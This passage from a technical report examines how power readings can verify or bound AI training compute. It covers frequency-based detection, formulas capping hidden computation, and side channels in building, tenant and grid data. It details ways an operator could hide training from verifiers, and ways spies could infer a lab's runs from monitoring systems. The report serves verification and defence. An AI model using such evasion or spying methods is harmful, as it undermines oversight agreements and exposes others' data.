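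Classifiers that use up to eight features of the recording, instead of the tracker's single score, still labelled at least 97% of each load as training. This figure is weak evidence of how often such loads occur or how closely real ones resemble training. The simulation models the loop that throws away its updates as identical to training, and the unrelated calculation as training with smoother transitions.

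The test does illustrate a limit that better software cannot remove. If two jobs produce the same power readings, no detector that sees only those readings can tell them apart. An operator with something to hide has no reason to imitate training, so the concern is harmless loads that resemble it, which could bring an honest site under suspicion.

Power controllers are probably the least worrying of these at a large site. The A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured showed its own oscillation at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. But each chip has a separate controller, so these oscillations would mostly cancel across the site, while the swings from synchronized training would add up.

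For other regular loads, a verifier could list each site's known lines and disregard them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. Making the list requires access to the site's hardware, and an operator who had seen the list could run its training at a listed frequency. The verifier could also set the alarm threshold from recordings of the site's permitted work but, like Kimpson's reference check on a single chip, this can fail if the operator trains a model during the recording.

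The tracker is also of limited use when an agreement permits some training. Fine-tuning and small training runs produce lines too, so an alarm would not by itself indicate a violation. The verifier would have to work out which job caused the line and how much computation that job used.

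## How much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out

An agreement that limits the size of training runs states the limit in operations, but a power meter measures energy. At a cooperative site, a verifier can roughly convert energy to operations by multiplication, because the operator says which chips it uses and how efficiently they run. A verifier who suspects hidden work needs to know the largest amount of computation that the operator could hide at a given power reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a second paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, derives a formula for this amount and applies it to measurements of NVIDIA's A100.

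### Why energy does not determine the number of operations

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch uses a little energy to charge part of the circuit. The energy per operation depends on how much circuitry the operation involves, how much of it switches, and the square of the supply voltage. A meter outside the chip doesn't measure these three factors, all of which the operator controls.

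The amount of circuitry depends mainly on the number format. Chips can represent a number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and newer ones with as few as 4. When the researchers multiplied matrices on an A100, the format that used the most energy (32-bit floating point) typically took 13.5 times as much per operation as the one that used the least (8-bit integers). Whether the data came from the chip's cache or its main memory changed the energy used by only about 4%, though it would probably matter more in work limited by memory speed.

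An operator's declared number format may not be enough to determine the number of operations either. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes software for the GB200 that replaces each 32-bit multiplication with several 16-bit ones. For large matrices, this was about 40% more energy-efficient, even though the chip performed more operations.

A chip's power draw depends partly on the data it processes, because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% during the same matrix multiplication, depending on the values in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarizes later tests, some of them on H100s, in which power changed by nearly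 40%. In the main A100 tests, the calculation took the same time whatever the values, so a verifier could not have used timing to tell which data the chip was processing.

Voltage changes with clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second. Over a typical range of 10% either way, an operation uses about 1.5 times as much energy at the highest voltage as at the lowest. Honest operators have ordinary reasons to use this range, such as saving energy. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports that lowering clock speeds on H100s and GB200s cut the energy per training token by up to 28%, with little loss of training speed. Some of that saving came from chips that were waiting for others, so it overstates the change in the energy used for the arithmetic itself. Slowing a chip further eventually stops saving energy.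 *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that when an A100 runs inference, the energy used for the same work rises again below a certain clock speed.

The energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across all the formats, data and memory arrangements that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

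Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. They suggest that a verifier might instead list possible explanations for each reading, such as one number of operations if the chip was training a certain model and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of the listed workloads.

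### Two caps on hidden work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* expresses the uncertainty about total computation as an interval. The lower end is the computation that the operator declared, and the upper end adds the most hidden work consistent with the power reading. The width, β, is expressed as a share of the machine's declared capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform over the whole period at peak speed in the declared number format. The derivation assumes that the meter is perfect and nobody has tampered with it, and that a separate check has confirmed that the declared work ran.

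Energy sets the first cap. The verifier has no grounds for an alarm as long as the total stays below the most that the declared work and the overhead could honestly have used. If they used less, the verifier cannot attribute the difference, and hidden work might account for it. Dividing that energy by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the cap:

energy cap = [*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) + *u*] ÷ *c*

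Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*_low and *r*_high are the lower and upper bounds on the energy it uses per operation, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation can use. *u* is the uncertainty in overhead energy, such as idle power and cooling, divided by the machine's capacity.

The second cap is machine time, since hidden work can only run in the time that declared work leaves free:

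time cap = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

The factor *γ* is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work's format. It is 1 if both use the same format, and 2 on an A100 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. The bound β is the smaller of the two caps.

Suppose that declared work fills half the capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.6 units of energy per operation, that a hidden operation uses at least 0.8 units, and that the overhead is known exactly. The energy cap is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. If both kinds of work use the same format, the time cap is 0.5, so β is the smaller of the two, 0.375. If the verifier narrows the declared work's energy use to between 1.0 and 1.1 units per operation, β falls to 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0625.

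More declared work raises the energy cap but lowers the time cap. With the wider range of energy per unit of work, the two caps are equal when declared work fills 57% of capacity, where β is 0.43. A verifier who wants a guarantee that holds for any amount of declared work has to quote this higher value of β.

Monitoring for longer does not reduce β. Random meter errors average out over time, but uncertainty about energy per operation does not, so the amount of computation that might be hidden keeps growing.

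### Values for the A100

To find β for a real chip, the researchers ran matrix multiplications with a known number of operations on an A100 and read the energy used from the chip's built-in counter. They assumed the verifier had confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. In that format, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Idle power varied between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what the chip had just been doing, and they widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for errors in the counter.

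To measure how much energy hidden computation uses, researchers added known amounts of extra computation to an otherwise identical ten-second period and recorded the increase in energy use. Each extra 8-bit operation used at least 0.51 picojoules.

With these values, β reaches 1.16 in the worst case, when declared work fills 42% of capacity. It can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations faster than the declared 16-bit ones. If hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case would be 0.66. The researchers think this restriction is reasonable if the concern is frontier training, because they do not consider 8-bit integers viable for it.

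The 1.16 figure assumes the least favorable value of every quantity, and perhaps no real job could reach them all at once. The researchers therefore compared pairs of runs that used almost the same energy, one with undeclared work and one without. The energy test did not detect hidden work of up to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for their A100s is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, if their measurements cover the full range of energy use.

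The upper figure could be higher for an operator who controls the clock speed, because the energy used by declared work could then vary more. The computing platform did not let the researchers set the clock speed, which stayed within about 3% of its middle value while they measured that energy. The upper figure could not exceed 2, the limit set by time for an A100 with no declared work.

### What the lower values require

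The researchers then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew more or could safely assume more. Each row of the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | What it demands | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Number format confirmed | The verifier checks that the declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| Declared work repeated | The operator provides its code and data, and the verifier has similar chips and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
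| Hidden work resembles part of a real language model | The verifier has to assume this | 0.071 |
| Chip in use throughout | The verifier assumes that overhead never falls to the level of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work on the verifier's chips shows how much energy the work uses on them. The remaining error is the difference in energy use between those chips and the operator's, which the researchers assumed to be 0.05 picojoules per operation. Their measurements on three more A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules per operation, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

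Clock speed is a bigger obstacle. Repeating a computation gives the right energy use only if the verifier runs it at the operator's clock speed and voltage. Without that information, β stays at about 1, and the operator would have shared its code and data for almost no gain in accuracy. The chips could report their own clock speed, the site could lock it, or an outside sensor might detect it. The researchers say that none of these methods can be deployed yet, so an inspector could not promise any of the three lower values of β.

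The largest proportional improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator is hiding useful computation. The 0.51 picojoules is the energy used per operation when multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. When the researchers measured a block from a real language model processing real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the same unexplained energy could power only a fifth as many hidden operations. But the researchers tested just two versions of one block and do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

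About two-thirds of the final 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted reading of the site's overhead would lower β to 0.030.

### Limits on total computation and limits on training

The 150 MW site in the earlier examples could perform at most 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at peak speed. The researchers do not extend their formula to whole sites, but if the A100 values applied there, a β of 0.41 would leave room for 2.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, as many as in the site's entire declared training run. A β of 0.059 would leave room for 4.1 × 10²⁵. This is below the 10²⁶ above which a US executive order temporarily required developers to report a model, but above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act imposes obligations. Energy readings alone therefore could not enforce either threshold at such a site with a β of 0.41, and could enforce only the higher one even under the strictest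 conditions.

States could avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting energy or chip-hours instead of operations. A trusted meter could show directly whether a site had used more than 324,000 megawatt-hours, which is what a 150 MW site uses in 90 days. But each more efficient generation of chips would do more computation with the same allowance, so states would have to keep lowering it.

A limit on training specifically raises a different problem, because β counts all operations regardless of purpose. The tracker of Kimpson and colleagues might detect a large synchronized run even when its energy could pass for declared work, but any estimate of the run's size is still subject to β. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, goes further and predicts that verifying only aggregates, such as a model's total training operations or the split between training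 and inference, will not be enough.

A pause is also hard to confirm if the chips stay on. For an A100 that the operator declares idle, the formula gives a β of about 0.26 from the uncertainty in idle power alone. Cutting the power to the chips would remove this uncertainty.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Measuring the clock speed from outside the chip would help most, because the lower values all depend on it. Circuits give off radio signals at their switching frequency, so an antenna beside the rack might work. A verifier who knew the clock speed could look up the corresponding voltage for that type of chip. The researchers suggest this but have not tried it.

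Someone also needs to repeat the A100 measurements on current chips, controlling the clock and running useful work in the newer, shorter number formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports about 1,926 trillion operations a second on a B200 with 16-bit numbers and about 7,700 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which makes *γ* 4 instead of 2. If everything else were the same as on the A100, the worst-case β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56. It might change further depending on how much power useful 4-bit work draws, which the A100 results don't indicate.

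For a whole site, the main source of uncertainty is overhead. If a verifier knew only that the PUE of the 150 MW site was between 1.15 and 1.25, the computing equipment could be receiving between 120 and 130 MW. The 10 MW difference is enough to power more than 7,000 chips. Separate meters on the cooling and the computing equipment would remove much of this uncertainty. A company could test how much remains by running known jobs in one building and comparing the energy they used with the operations they performed.

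How the power draw changes over time might also narrow the range. The formula uses only total energy, but chips can't change their power arbitrarily fast, and a schedule the operator declared in advance would rule out some explanations of a reading. Using this information would require a tested model of how a whole cluster's power draw responds to its workload.

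## What building-management and monitoring systems give away

Data centers already measure their own power use, so a spy may not have to install a meter. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems for AI data centers, describes every layer of the power chain as densely instrumented. Staff use the readings to prevent overheating, find faults and bill customers. A spy could use them to work out how a site divides its computing between training and other work, which outsiders can rarely find out.

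### Who records what

The building-management system collects readings and alarms from around the building and adjusts the cooling. Other systems record more detail about particular equipment.

| System | What it records | Who else may see the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Chip dashboards | Power, temperature and activity of each GPU | Cloud customers who rent the chips |
| Rack power strips | Power drawn by each rack | Landlord, equipment maker |
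| Power monitors | Current and voltage, from the main supply down to the racks | Landlord |
| Backup supplies | Load and battery condition | Equipment maker, maintenance contractor |
| Coolant units | Water flow, pressure and temperature | Equipment maker, maintenance contractor |
| Building-management system | Power, cooling and alarms for the whole building | Landlord, contractors |

Chip counters like those Rahman and Tajdari used can supply a reading every second. Rack meters can be much slower, and those in the demand-adjustment trial reported every 20 seconds or every minute. Building-management systems mostly track air and water temperatures, which change slowly, so they rarely need more than one reading a minute. Most building records are therefore too coarse to show a training run's iteration cadence, but they can show when the run starts and stops and how much power it uses.

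The readings often reach people outside the lab. In a colocation data center, a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The landlord meters each tenant's power, partly to enforce limits on its use, so a tenant can't hide its total load from the landlord. Equipment makers may have access too. *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Energy, says that makers of backup power supplies have added internet features and that owners routinely connect the devices to networks for monitoring and maintenance. *State of CPS Security*, a 2026 survey by the security company Claroty, reports that some sensors send their readings to cloud services that predict when equipment will need repair. A maintenance company could therefore incidentally hold a record of a lab's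 computing.

### One day of readings

Suppose that a lab's building has ten halls and stores one reading a minute. Halls 1–6 work on a single training run, and halls 7–10 answer customers' requests. Each hall draws 2.8 MW when its chips are busy and a quarter of that when they are idle. Water enters each hall at 30 °C and flows at a constant 67 liters a second. The temperature of the returning water then gives the heat output:

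heat in kilowatts = 4.2 × liters per second × temperature rise in °C

A rise of 10 °C means about 2,800 kW, so someone who had only the cooling records could still calculate the load.

| Time | Event | Power in each of halls 1–6 | Water returning from each | Power in halls 7–10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:59 | Chips idle | 0.7 MW | 32.5 °C | 6.0 MW |
| 09:01 | Run starts | 2.8 MW | 32.5 °C | 6.0 MW |
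| 09:10 | Run continues | 2.8 MW | 40 °C | 6.2 MW |
| 14:02 | Checkpoint | 2.1 MW | 40 °C | 8.9 MW |
| 14:32 | Crash | 0.7 MW | 40 °C | 9.0 MW |
| 14:41 | Repair | 0.7 MW | 32.5 °C | 9.0 MW |
| 14:50 | Restart | 2.8 MW | 32.5 °C | 9.1 MW |
| 23:00 | Run continues | 2.8 MW | 40 °C | 7.0 MW |

Six of the ten halls change their power draw in the same minute, which suggests that they are running the same job. Together they draw 16.8 MW, enough for about 12,000 chips at 1.4 kW each. The whole building draws 23 MW at 09:10, so someone who saw only that total and attributed all of it to the job would overestimate the job's size by 37%. The water temperature shows the same events several minutes later, because the water takes time to reach the sensor and the pipes take time to warm or cool.

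The records also show how much time the lab lost to the crash. During the checkpoint at 14:02, power fell to the idle level for 20 seconds, which lowered the one-minute average to 2.1 MW. If that was the last checkpoint before the crash at 14:32, the lab lost 30 minutes of training and another 18 minutes while the chips stood idle. Alarms can help explain why training stopped. If a rack in hall 4 triggered a coolant-leak alarm at 14:31, the lab probably didn't choose to stop.

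The crash is better evidence of training than the start, because a lab might also start six halls at once to test new hardware or run a large batch of inference. A leak in one rack would stop a synchronized training run across all six halls, but it would not normally stop inference servers in the other five, because they work independently. Some scientific simulations also stop when one machine fails, so the pattern is not conclusive unless the observer knows that the building does only AI work.

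Months of such readings show when training runs started and ended. A long run appears as weeks of nearly constant power in the same halls, with short gaps where it was interrupted. A run interrupted as often as Llama 3's would have hundreds of these gaps. An analyst could compare old logs with the lab's model release dates to work out how long the lab usually takes to release a model after a run ends, then use that interval to predict the next release. Stealing the logs once would be enough to learn the interval, but the thief would need continuing access to see when the next run ended.

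### Neighbors in a shared data center

A rival could also rent space near a lab's servers. In 2017 and 2018, researchers studied what tenants can learn about each other, though they were concerned with sabotage. Landlords commonly sell about 20% more power capacity than they have, because tenants seldom all need their full share at once. A malicious tenant could cause an overload by raising its own power use when the others were busiest, but it would have to know when that was.

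*Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) estimated other tenants' load from the warm air that drifts between racks. It simulated a 200 kW room in which the attacker had six racks with six temperature sensors and the other tenants had 42 racks. The attacker combined the temperatures with a rough model of the room's airflow. Its estimates of the other tenants' total power were wrong by only about 3% on average, partly because much of that power was constant. Heat took up to 100 seconds to reach the sensors, and the estimate took up to 15 minutes to catch up with a large jump. Such estimates would be good enough to date the start of a long run, but they could miss much of an 18-minute crash.

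*Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used the noise of cooling fans instead. Heat and noise carry only 5 to 10 meters, according to *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018), which found a faster signal in the power lines. A server's power supply switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second, causing small voltage ripples that grow as the server draws more power. An attacker could measure these ripples with a coin-sized circuit hidden in one of its own servers.

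Islam and Ren tested this for 12 hours on 13 servers divided among an attacker and three other tenants. They could tell the tenants apart because different models of power supply switch at different frequencies. The strength of the ripples followed each tenant's power closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The attacker could tell from the ripples when a tenant's power rose and fell, but not how many watts the tenant used. They only simulated the attack for the three-phase wiring of large data centers, by combining 50 altered copies of their recordings. In the most complicated layout, the attacker would need racks on three separate circuits.

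Neither the heat study nor the voltage study tried to recognize AI training. Islam and Ren analyzed the voltage in one-second segments, which are short enough to show a crash but would hide a training rhythm of one iteration a second. Shorter segments might reveal it. *Rented Oscillations* (2026), which models shared data centers, treats inference as a nearly constant load, so a neighbor's training run should stand out against it. The largest runs fill whole buildings and have no close neighbors, so this kind of spying threatens smaller runs in rented space more.

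Tenants may also learn about each other from software. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) considers tenants who share a limited store of energy at peak hours by exchanging summaries of their use and a common price. A malicious tenant could follow the rules and still use these messages to learn about the others. The messages are coarse, but they are more informative to a tenant who already knows something about the target.

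### Identifying a model on a shared chip

Cloud companies can split one GPU among several customers and give each a separate share of its circuits and memory. But the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, so one customer's readings also reflect the others' work. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such readings could identify a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models.

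Researchers ran already trained models on an NVIDIA A40 and recorded its power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes. They used NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which did not need administrator rights. They then used 100 recordings of each model to train and test a classifier. It identified, with an average accuracy of 89%, which of four families a public language model belonged to. Among nine models the researchers had built, it always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units that relate words to one another. When they also ran a large matrix multiplication on the same GPU, the accuracy for families stayed at about 89%.

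A real spy would have a harder task. The classifier only had to distinguish among a few known models. Its 100% accuracy within Meta's family, for example, involved just two models. Chaudhuri and colleagues also let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, though they argue that a spy watching a continuous job would not need to. The public language models tested had at most about 3 billion parameters. All the tests used inference, so they do not show that power and temperature can identify a model during training. A lab would also be unlikely to share individual chips with strangers during a large training run, so *Energon* is more relevant to small companies that rent part of a GPU.

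### Known exposures

In its warning about backup power supplies, CISA said that intruders had already gained access to internet-connected devices, often through unchanged default passwords. In 2025 the agency also issued advisories on flaws in data-center monitoring software. One covered Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert, and another, *Sunbird DCIM dcTrack and Power IQ* (2025), warned that flaws in those two products could allow unauthorized access. Neither advisory describes a known theft of data. More such flaws probably exist than are publicly known, since Uptime Institute's *DCIM vulnerabilities increase threat of cyberattacks* (2025) found that few suppliers of this software actively publish theirs.

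Claroty examined about 174,000 power, cooling and other infrastructure devices in some of the world's biggest data centers. Fewer than 1% were directly reachable from the internet, but 18% were one step away from a system with risky outside connections, as were 41% of rack power strips. Most power monitors and building-management systems used insecure protocols. Two common ones, Modbus and BACnet, send readings unencrypted, so an intruder on the network could read them without breaking into each device. Claroty sells protection for such equipment, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

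TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* offers weaker evidence. It counted 6,300 internet-reachable industrial and building-control devices within a kilometer of a US data center, but some may belong to neighboring buildings. TrendAI found exposed devices more often around data centers built since 2021 (13.1%) than around those built before 2010 (4.9%).

Claroty also describes a data theft reported in April 2026. The threat-intelligence company Vecert said that the Russian hacker group Killnet had attacked STOR, a French data center, and Alpha Technologies, a supplier of backup power, and had taken energy and monitoring data. Killnet claimed access to 120,000 backup power supplies on 6,000 networks. If the claim is true, one supplier's systems gave the group a way into thousands of customers' networks.

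No such break-in is publicly known to have revealed a lab's AI training. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an intruder who copies logs disrupts nothing, and a lab that discovered the theft would have little reason to announce it.

### What protection costs

CISA advises users of the Schneider software to keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and separate them from business networks. Claroty notes that data centers connect these systems to business software and cloud services for good reasons, such as saving energy and predicting failures. A site that cuts the connections has to do this work with its own staff and software.

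A lab could also let equipment makers connect only when something breaks and an employee is watching. The makers would miss early signs of trouble, and repairs might take longer. In the imagined building, the run would lose 12,000 chip-hours for each extra hour of repair.

Storing coarser logs would hide less than you might expect. The next table shows the lowest stored reading for one of the six training halls. That hall normally draws 2.8 MW.

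| Period averaged | 20-second checkpoint | 18-minute crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.1 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 MW | 1.0 MW |
| 1 hour | 2.79 MW | 2.2 MW |
| 1 day | 2.80 MW | 2.77 MW |

Hourly averages hide the checkpoint but still show the crash. Even daily averages show the start of a long run, because the hall's power rises from 0.7 to 2.8 MW and stays there. Engineers also need detailed readings to diagnose brief faults. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the detailed readings on site for a few days and then store only daily totals for the whole building. Someone who stole the data would then get no long record of which halls had worked together, though a run as large as the one in the example would still be visible in the totals.

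Landlords have a reason to collect more detailed power data. Islam and Ren suggest monitoring each tenant's power closely to catch a saboteur, but this would also create a more detailed record of every honest tenant's work.

Islam and colleagues recommend sealing off the aisles to stop neighbors from spying through the warm air that drifts between racks. In their simulation, an attacker did little better than chance when the sealing contained 99% of the heat. Voltage ripples are harder to suppress because filters only weaken them and can block legitimate signals on the same power lines. Supplying servers with direct current would remove the cause of the ripples, but every server would need a new power supply.

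NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers should turn off power and temperature readings on shared GPUs when security matters. The researchers suggest limiting the readings to administrators and sending other users a warning if the chip overheats. Those users would then find it harder to tell why their work had slowed.

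## What substation and grid data show

A lab can keep its own building records private, but it can't stop its electricity suppliers from measuring how much power it uses. Utilities meter the load for billing, and grid operators monitor it to balance supply and demand. What these readings show about training depends mainly on how often they are taken.

| Data | Interval | Who holds it | Site is on | Large job starts or crashes | High load lasts for weeks | Cadence |
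|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional demand | 1 hour | Anyone | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Billing meter | 15 minutes | Utility, customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control-room telemetry | 1–5 seconds | Grid operator, utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow cycles only |
| Synchronized grid sensors | 30–120 readings a second | Utility, grid operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plug-in sensors | Varies | Private companies, universities | No | Very large losses only | No | Perhaps, close to the site |

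The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for each region, but a single site rarely stands out in those figures. Just before a disturbance in July 2026, PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, was serving 99,984 MW. A 150 MW site would have been 0.15% of that, and changes in the weather move regional demand by far more.

### What each interval leaves visible

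A billing meter typically stores the average load over 15 minutes. If a training run makes a site's power swing by 30 MW once a second, then by the averaging formula given earlier, at most 1/(π × 1 × 900) of the swing, or about 11 kW, remains in the stored readings. A meter accurate to 0.2% could be wrong by 300 kW on a 150 MW site, so nobody could recover the cadence from billing data.

An analyst can use 15-minute average loads to date an abrupt start or stop to within a minute or so, provided the load was steady before and after it. For example, if a job raises the load from 50 to 150 MW at 10:05 and holds it there, the meter records an average of 117 MW for the interval from 10:00 to 10:15, then 150 MW. Since 117 is about two-thirds of the way from 50 to 150, the job must have been running for the last two-thirds of the interval, or since about 10:05.

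Control rooms get new readings every 1 to 5 seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report by Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026). If each reading is a snapshot, a one-second cycle will appear as scatter, so the operator can see that the load is varying but not how fast. This happened in July 2025 on Dominion's grid in Northern Virginia, where a data center's load was cycling about every 2.5 seconds. An overload alarm on the line that fed it kept switching on and off because only some readings caught the top of the swing. Even with one reading a second, an operator can only track cycles longer than two seconds.

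Phasor measurement units are synchronized sensors that estimate the size and timing of the grid's voltage and current waves 30 to 120 times a second. Utilities installed them to watch for slow oscillations of 0.1 to 2 Hz between distant power plants. Chatterjee and colleagues consider them highly effective in that range, which includes most of the published cadences of training runs. Many utilities therefore already own equipment that can record a training run's cadence, if a sensor is close enough to the site.

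The sensors are much less reliable for faster oscillations. In October 2024, a sensor at a Texas cryptocurrency mine that reported 30 times a second showed an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW. A waveform recorder at the same site, which sampled the current and voltage directly, measured about 23 Hz and 50 MW. The sensor reported too seldom to capture the true frequency, and its filters halved the oscillation's measured size. Waveform recorders avoid both errors, but they produce so much data that most save it only during disturbances.

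Plug-in sensors measure voltage or frequency at an ordinary wall outlet, so their owners don't need a utility's permission. When 1,500 MW of data-center load disappeared in July 2024, grid frequency rose by only 0.047 Hz, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. By proportion, stopping a 150 MW job would raise the frequency by about 0.005 Hz, which is less than its normal drift. Because frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, the reading also wouldn't show where the job had been running.

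Voltage is more local. In 2024 Bloomberg used readings from Whisker Labs' household sensors to link distorted voltage to data centers within 50 miles, a radius much too wide to single out one site's activity. It is an open question whether a sensor on the same street could detect the cadence of a training run, and testing this would be cheap.

### A year of cycles at one substation

The best public record of a data center's cyclic power draw comes from Dominion, in the 0.40 Hz case mentioned earlier, where engineers mistook a computing load for an unstable grid. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the cycle to one data center rated at 100 MW, then examined about a year of readings, back to the day it was first connected.

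They found three rhythms at different times:

- From mid-June to early September 2024, the load cycled at 0.7 Hz. This rhythm never came back.
- The most common rhythm was 0.2 Hz. In December 2024 its frequency kept changing, but in 2025 it was steady.
- The 0.4 Hz rhythm appeared almost a year after the site opened.

Each pattern lasted at least several days, as one would expect if the site ran a series of long synchronized jobs. The changing frequency in December resembles the drift that Kimpson and colleagues had to assume in their simulation. But Mishra and colleagues don't identify the computing work behind any of the three patterns, so the record can't be used to confirm that a detector would be right to call them training. They say that asking data-center customers is valuable but can't be done for every site.

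The record also suggests two changes to the simulated tests. A 0.2 Hz line is too slow for the tracker of Kimpson and colleagues, though the tracker might still detect a harmonic at 0.4 or 0.6 Hz, because cycles with sharp edges also produce peaks at multiples of their own frequency. If the site was running near its rated power, the 10–15 MW swings were also at most half as deep as the 30% dip in Ko and Zhu's model.

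The cycle was harder to detect farther from the data center. It was obvious on the line that supplied the area, especially after another line failed and all the power had to come from one direction. One substation further up, several lines and transformers shared the swing. Mishra and colleagues found no significant response at the nearest power plant, which has a capacity of 700 MW. An observer would need readings from the site's own substation or the line that feeds it.

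Some direct evidence comes from sites known to do AI work. Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce a load profile that NERC published from a real AI data center, with both slow and fast cycles, and say that the utility American Electric Power has reported similar ones. They also warn that ordinary data centers can oscillate when the controls of their power electronics are badly set, as at the Texas mine. A cycle in a substation's readings is therefore a reason to investigate the site, but doesn't establish what the site is doing.

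### When data centers drop off the grid

The most dramatic events visible from the grid are not evidence of training, though they can be mistaken for it. On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester on a line in Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers, dropped off the grid. NERC found that many data centers count voltage dips and switch to backup power after the third one in a minute, and staff then have to reconnect them by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

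PJM had a similar loss in February 2025 and a much larger one on July 22, 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data-center load dropped off the grid in two waves. The first group of sites dropped off in response to a failed line. The loss of their load raised the voltage, which caused the second group to drop off.

A utility's meter would show each of these sites drawing almost no power, even though batteries and generators kept the computers running. An observer could mistake this for a pause or a failed training run for hours. The size of the drop can help distinguish them, because a site on backup power takes nearly nothing from the grid, while idle chips after a crash still draw roughly a quarter of their former power, plus some for cooling. The number of sites affected also helps, since a voltage dip tends to affect many at once and a crash affects only one.

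An operator could also try to hide the start of a training run by first moving the building to its own generators and blaming a grid disturbance. This would not work for long without a lot of fuel, and the utility could check its records for a matching voltage dip.

### Shared lines, gas turbines and steady inference

Several customers often share one feeder, the line that carries power out from a substation. If a small AI site draws 7 MW on a feeder that also supplies a factory and a shopping center, the feeder's total is a poor guide to the site's computing. The largest sites are easier to measure separately, because a load of 100 MW or more usually needs its own connection, but an observer still has to measure every supply to the site. The data center in Mishra and colleagues' study normally divided its load about equally between two supplies, but in July 2025 it temporarily moved everything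 to one. An observer with only one meter would have seen the load double or disappear with no change in the computing.

On-site gas turbines can hide the size of a training run more easily than the changes in its power use. Suppose a 150 MW site generates a constant 100 MW and takes the rest from the grid. The utility's meter reads 50 MW, a third of the true load, but the grid has to supply all the variation. If the turbines or a battery follow the load instead, the meter reading may stay flat. If the site isn't connected to the grid, the utility has no readings, though the gas supplier could estimate the load from the site's fuel use.

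Steady inference is the hardest workload to distinguish from training with coarse data. A company that runs a model continuously on large batches of documents may use almost constant power for weeks, just as a training run does. Interruptions as frequent as those in Llama 3's training help distinguish the two, because each one stops the whole job at once. In 15-minute data, a load that repeatedly falls by most of its value and then recovers looks more like training than inference. A training run on more reliable hardware, or one that restarts within a minute or two, would show fewer of these drops.

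### What large loads have to tell the grid

Until recently, American grid companies knew little about the data centers they served. NERC reviewed 33,282 MW of operating data-center load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. NERC's response would give utilities much more information about AI sites.

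In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asking grid planners to collect each site's expected minimum and maximum load, how fast the load can rise and fall, and how much of it goes to computing rather than cooling. NERC also asks them to record what each site is used for, listing AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining separately, and suggests giving percentages for sites with more than one use. Planners would then have a record of the split between training and inference. A significant change of use, such as from mining to AI training, should trigger a new review. Utilities are also supposed to install recorders that run continuously at low resolution and capture disturbances at high resolution. Grid companies had to report by August on what they had done, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the recommendations.

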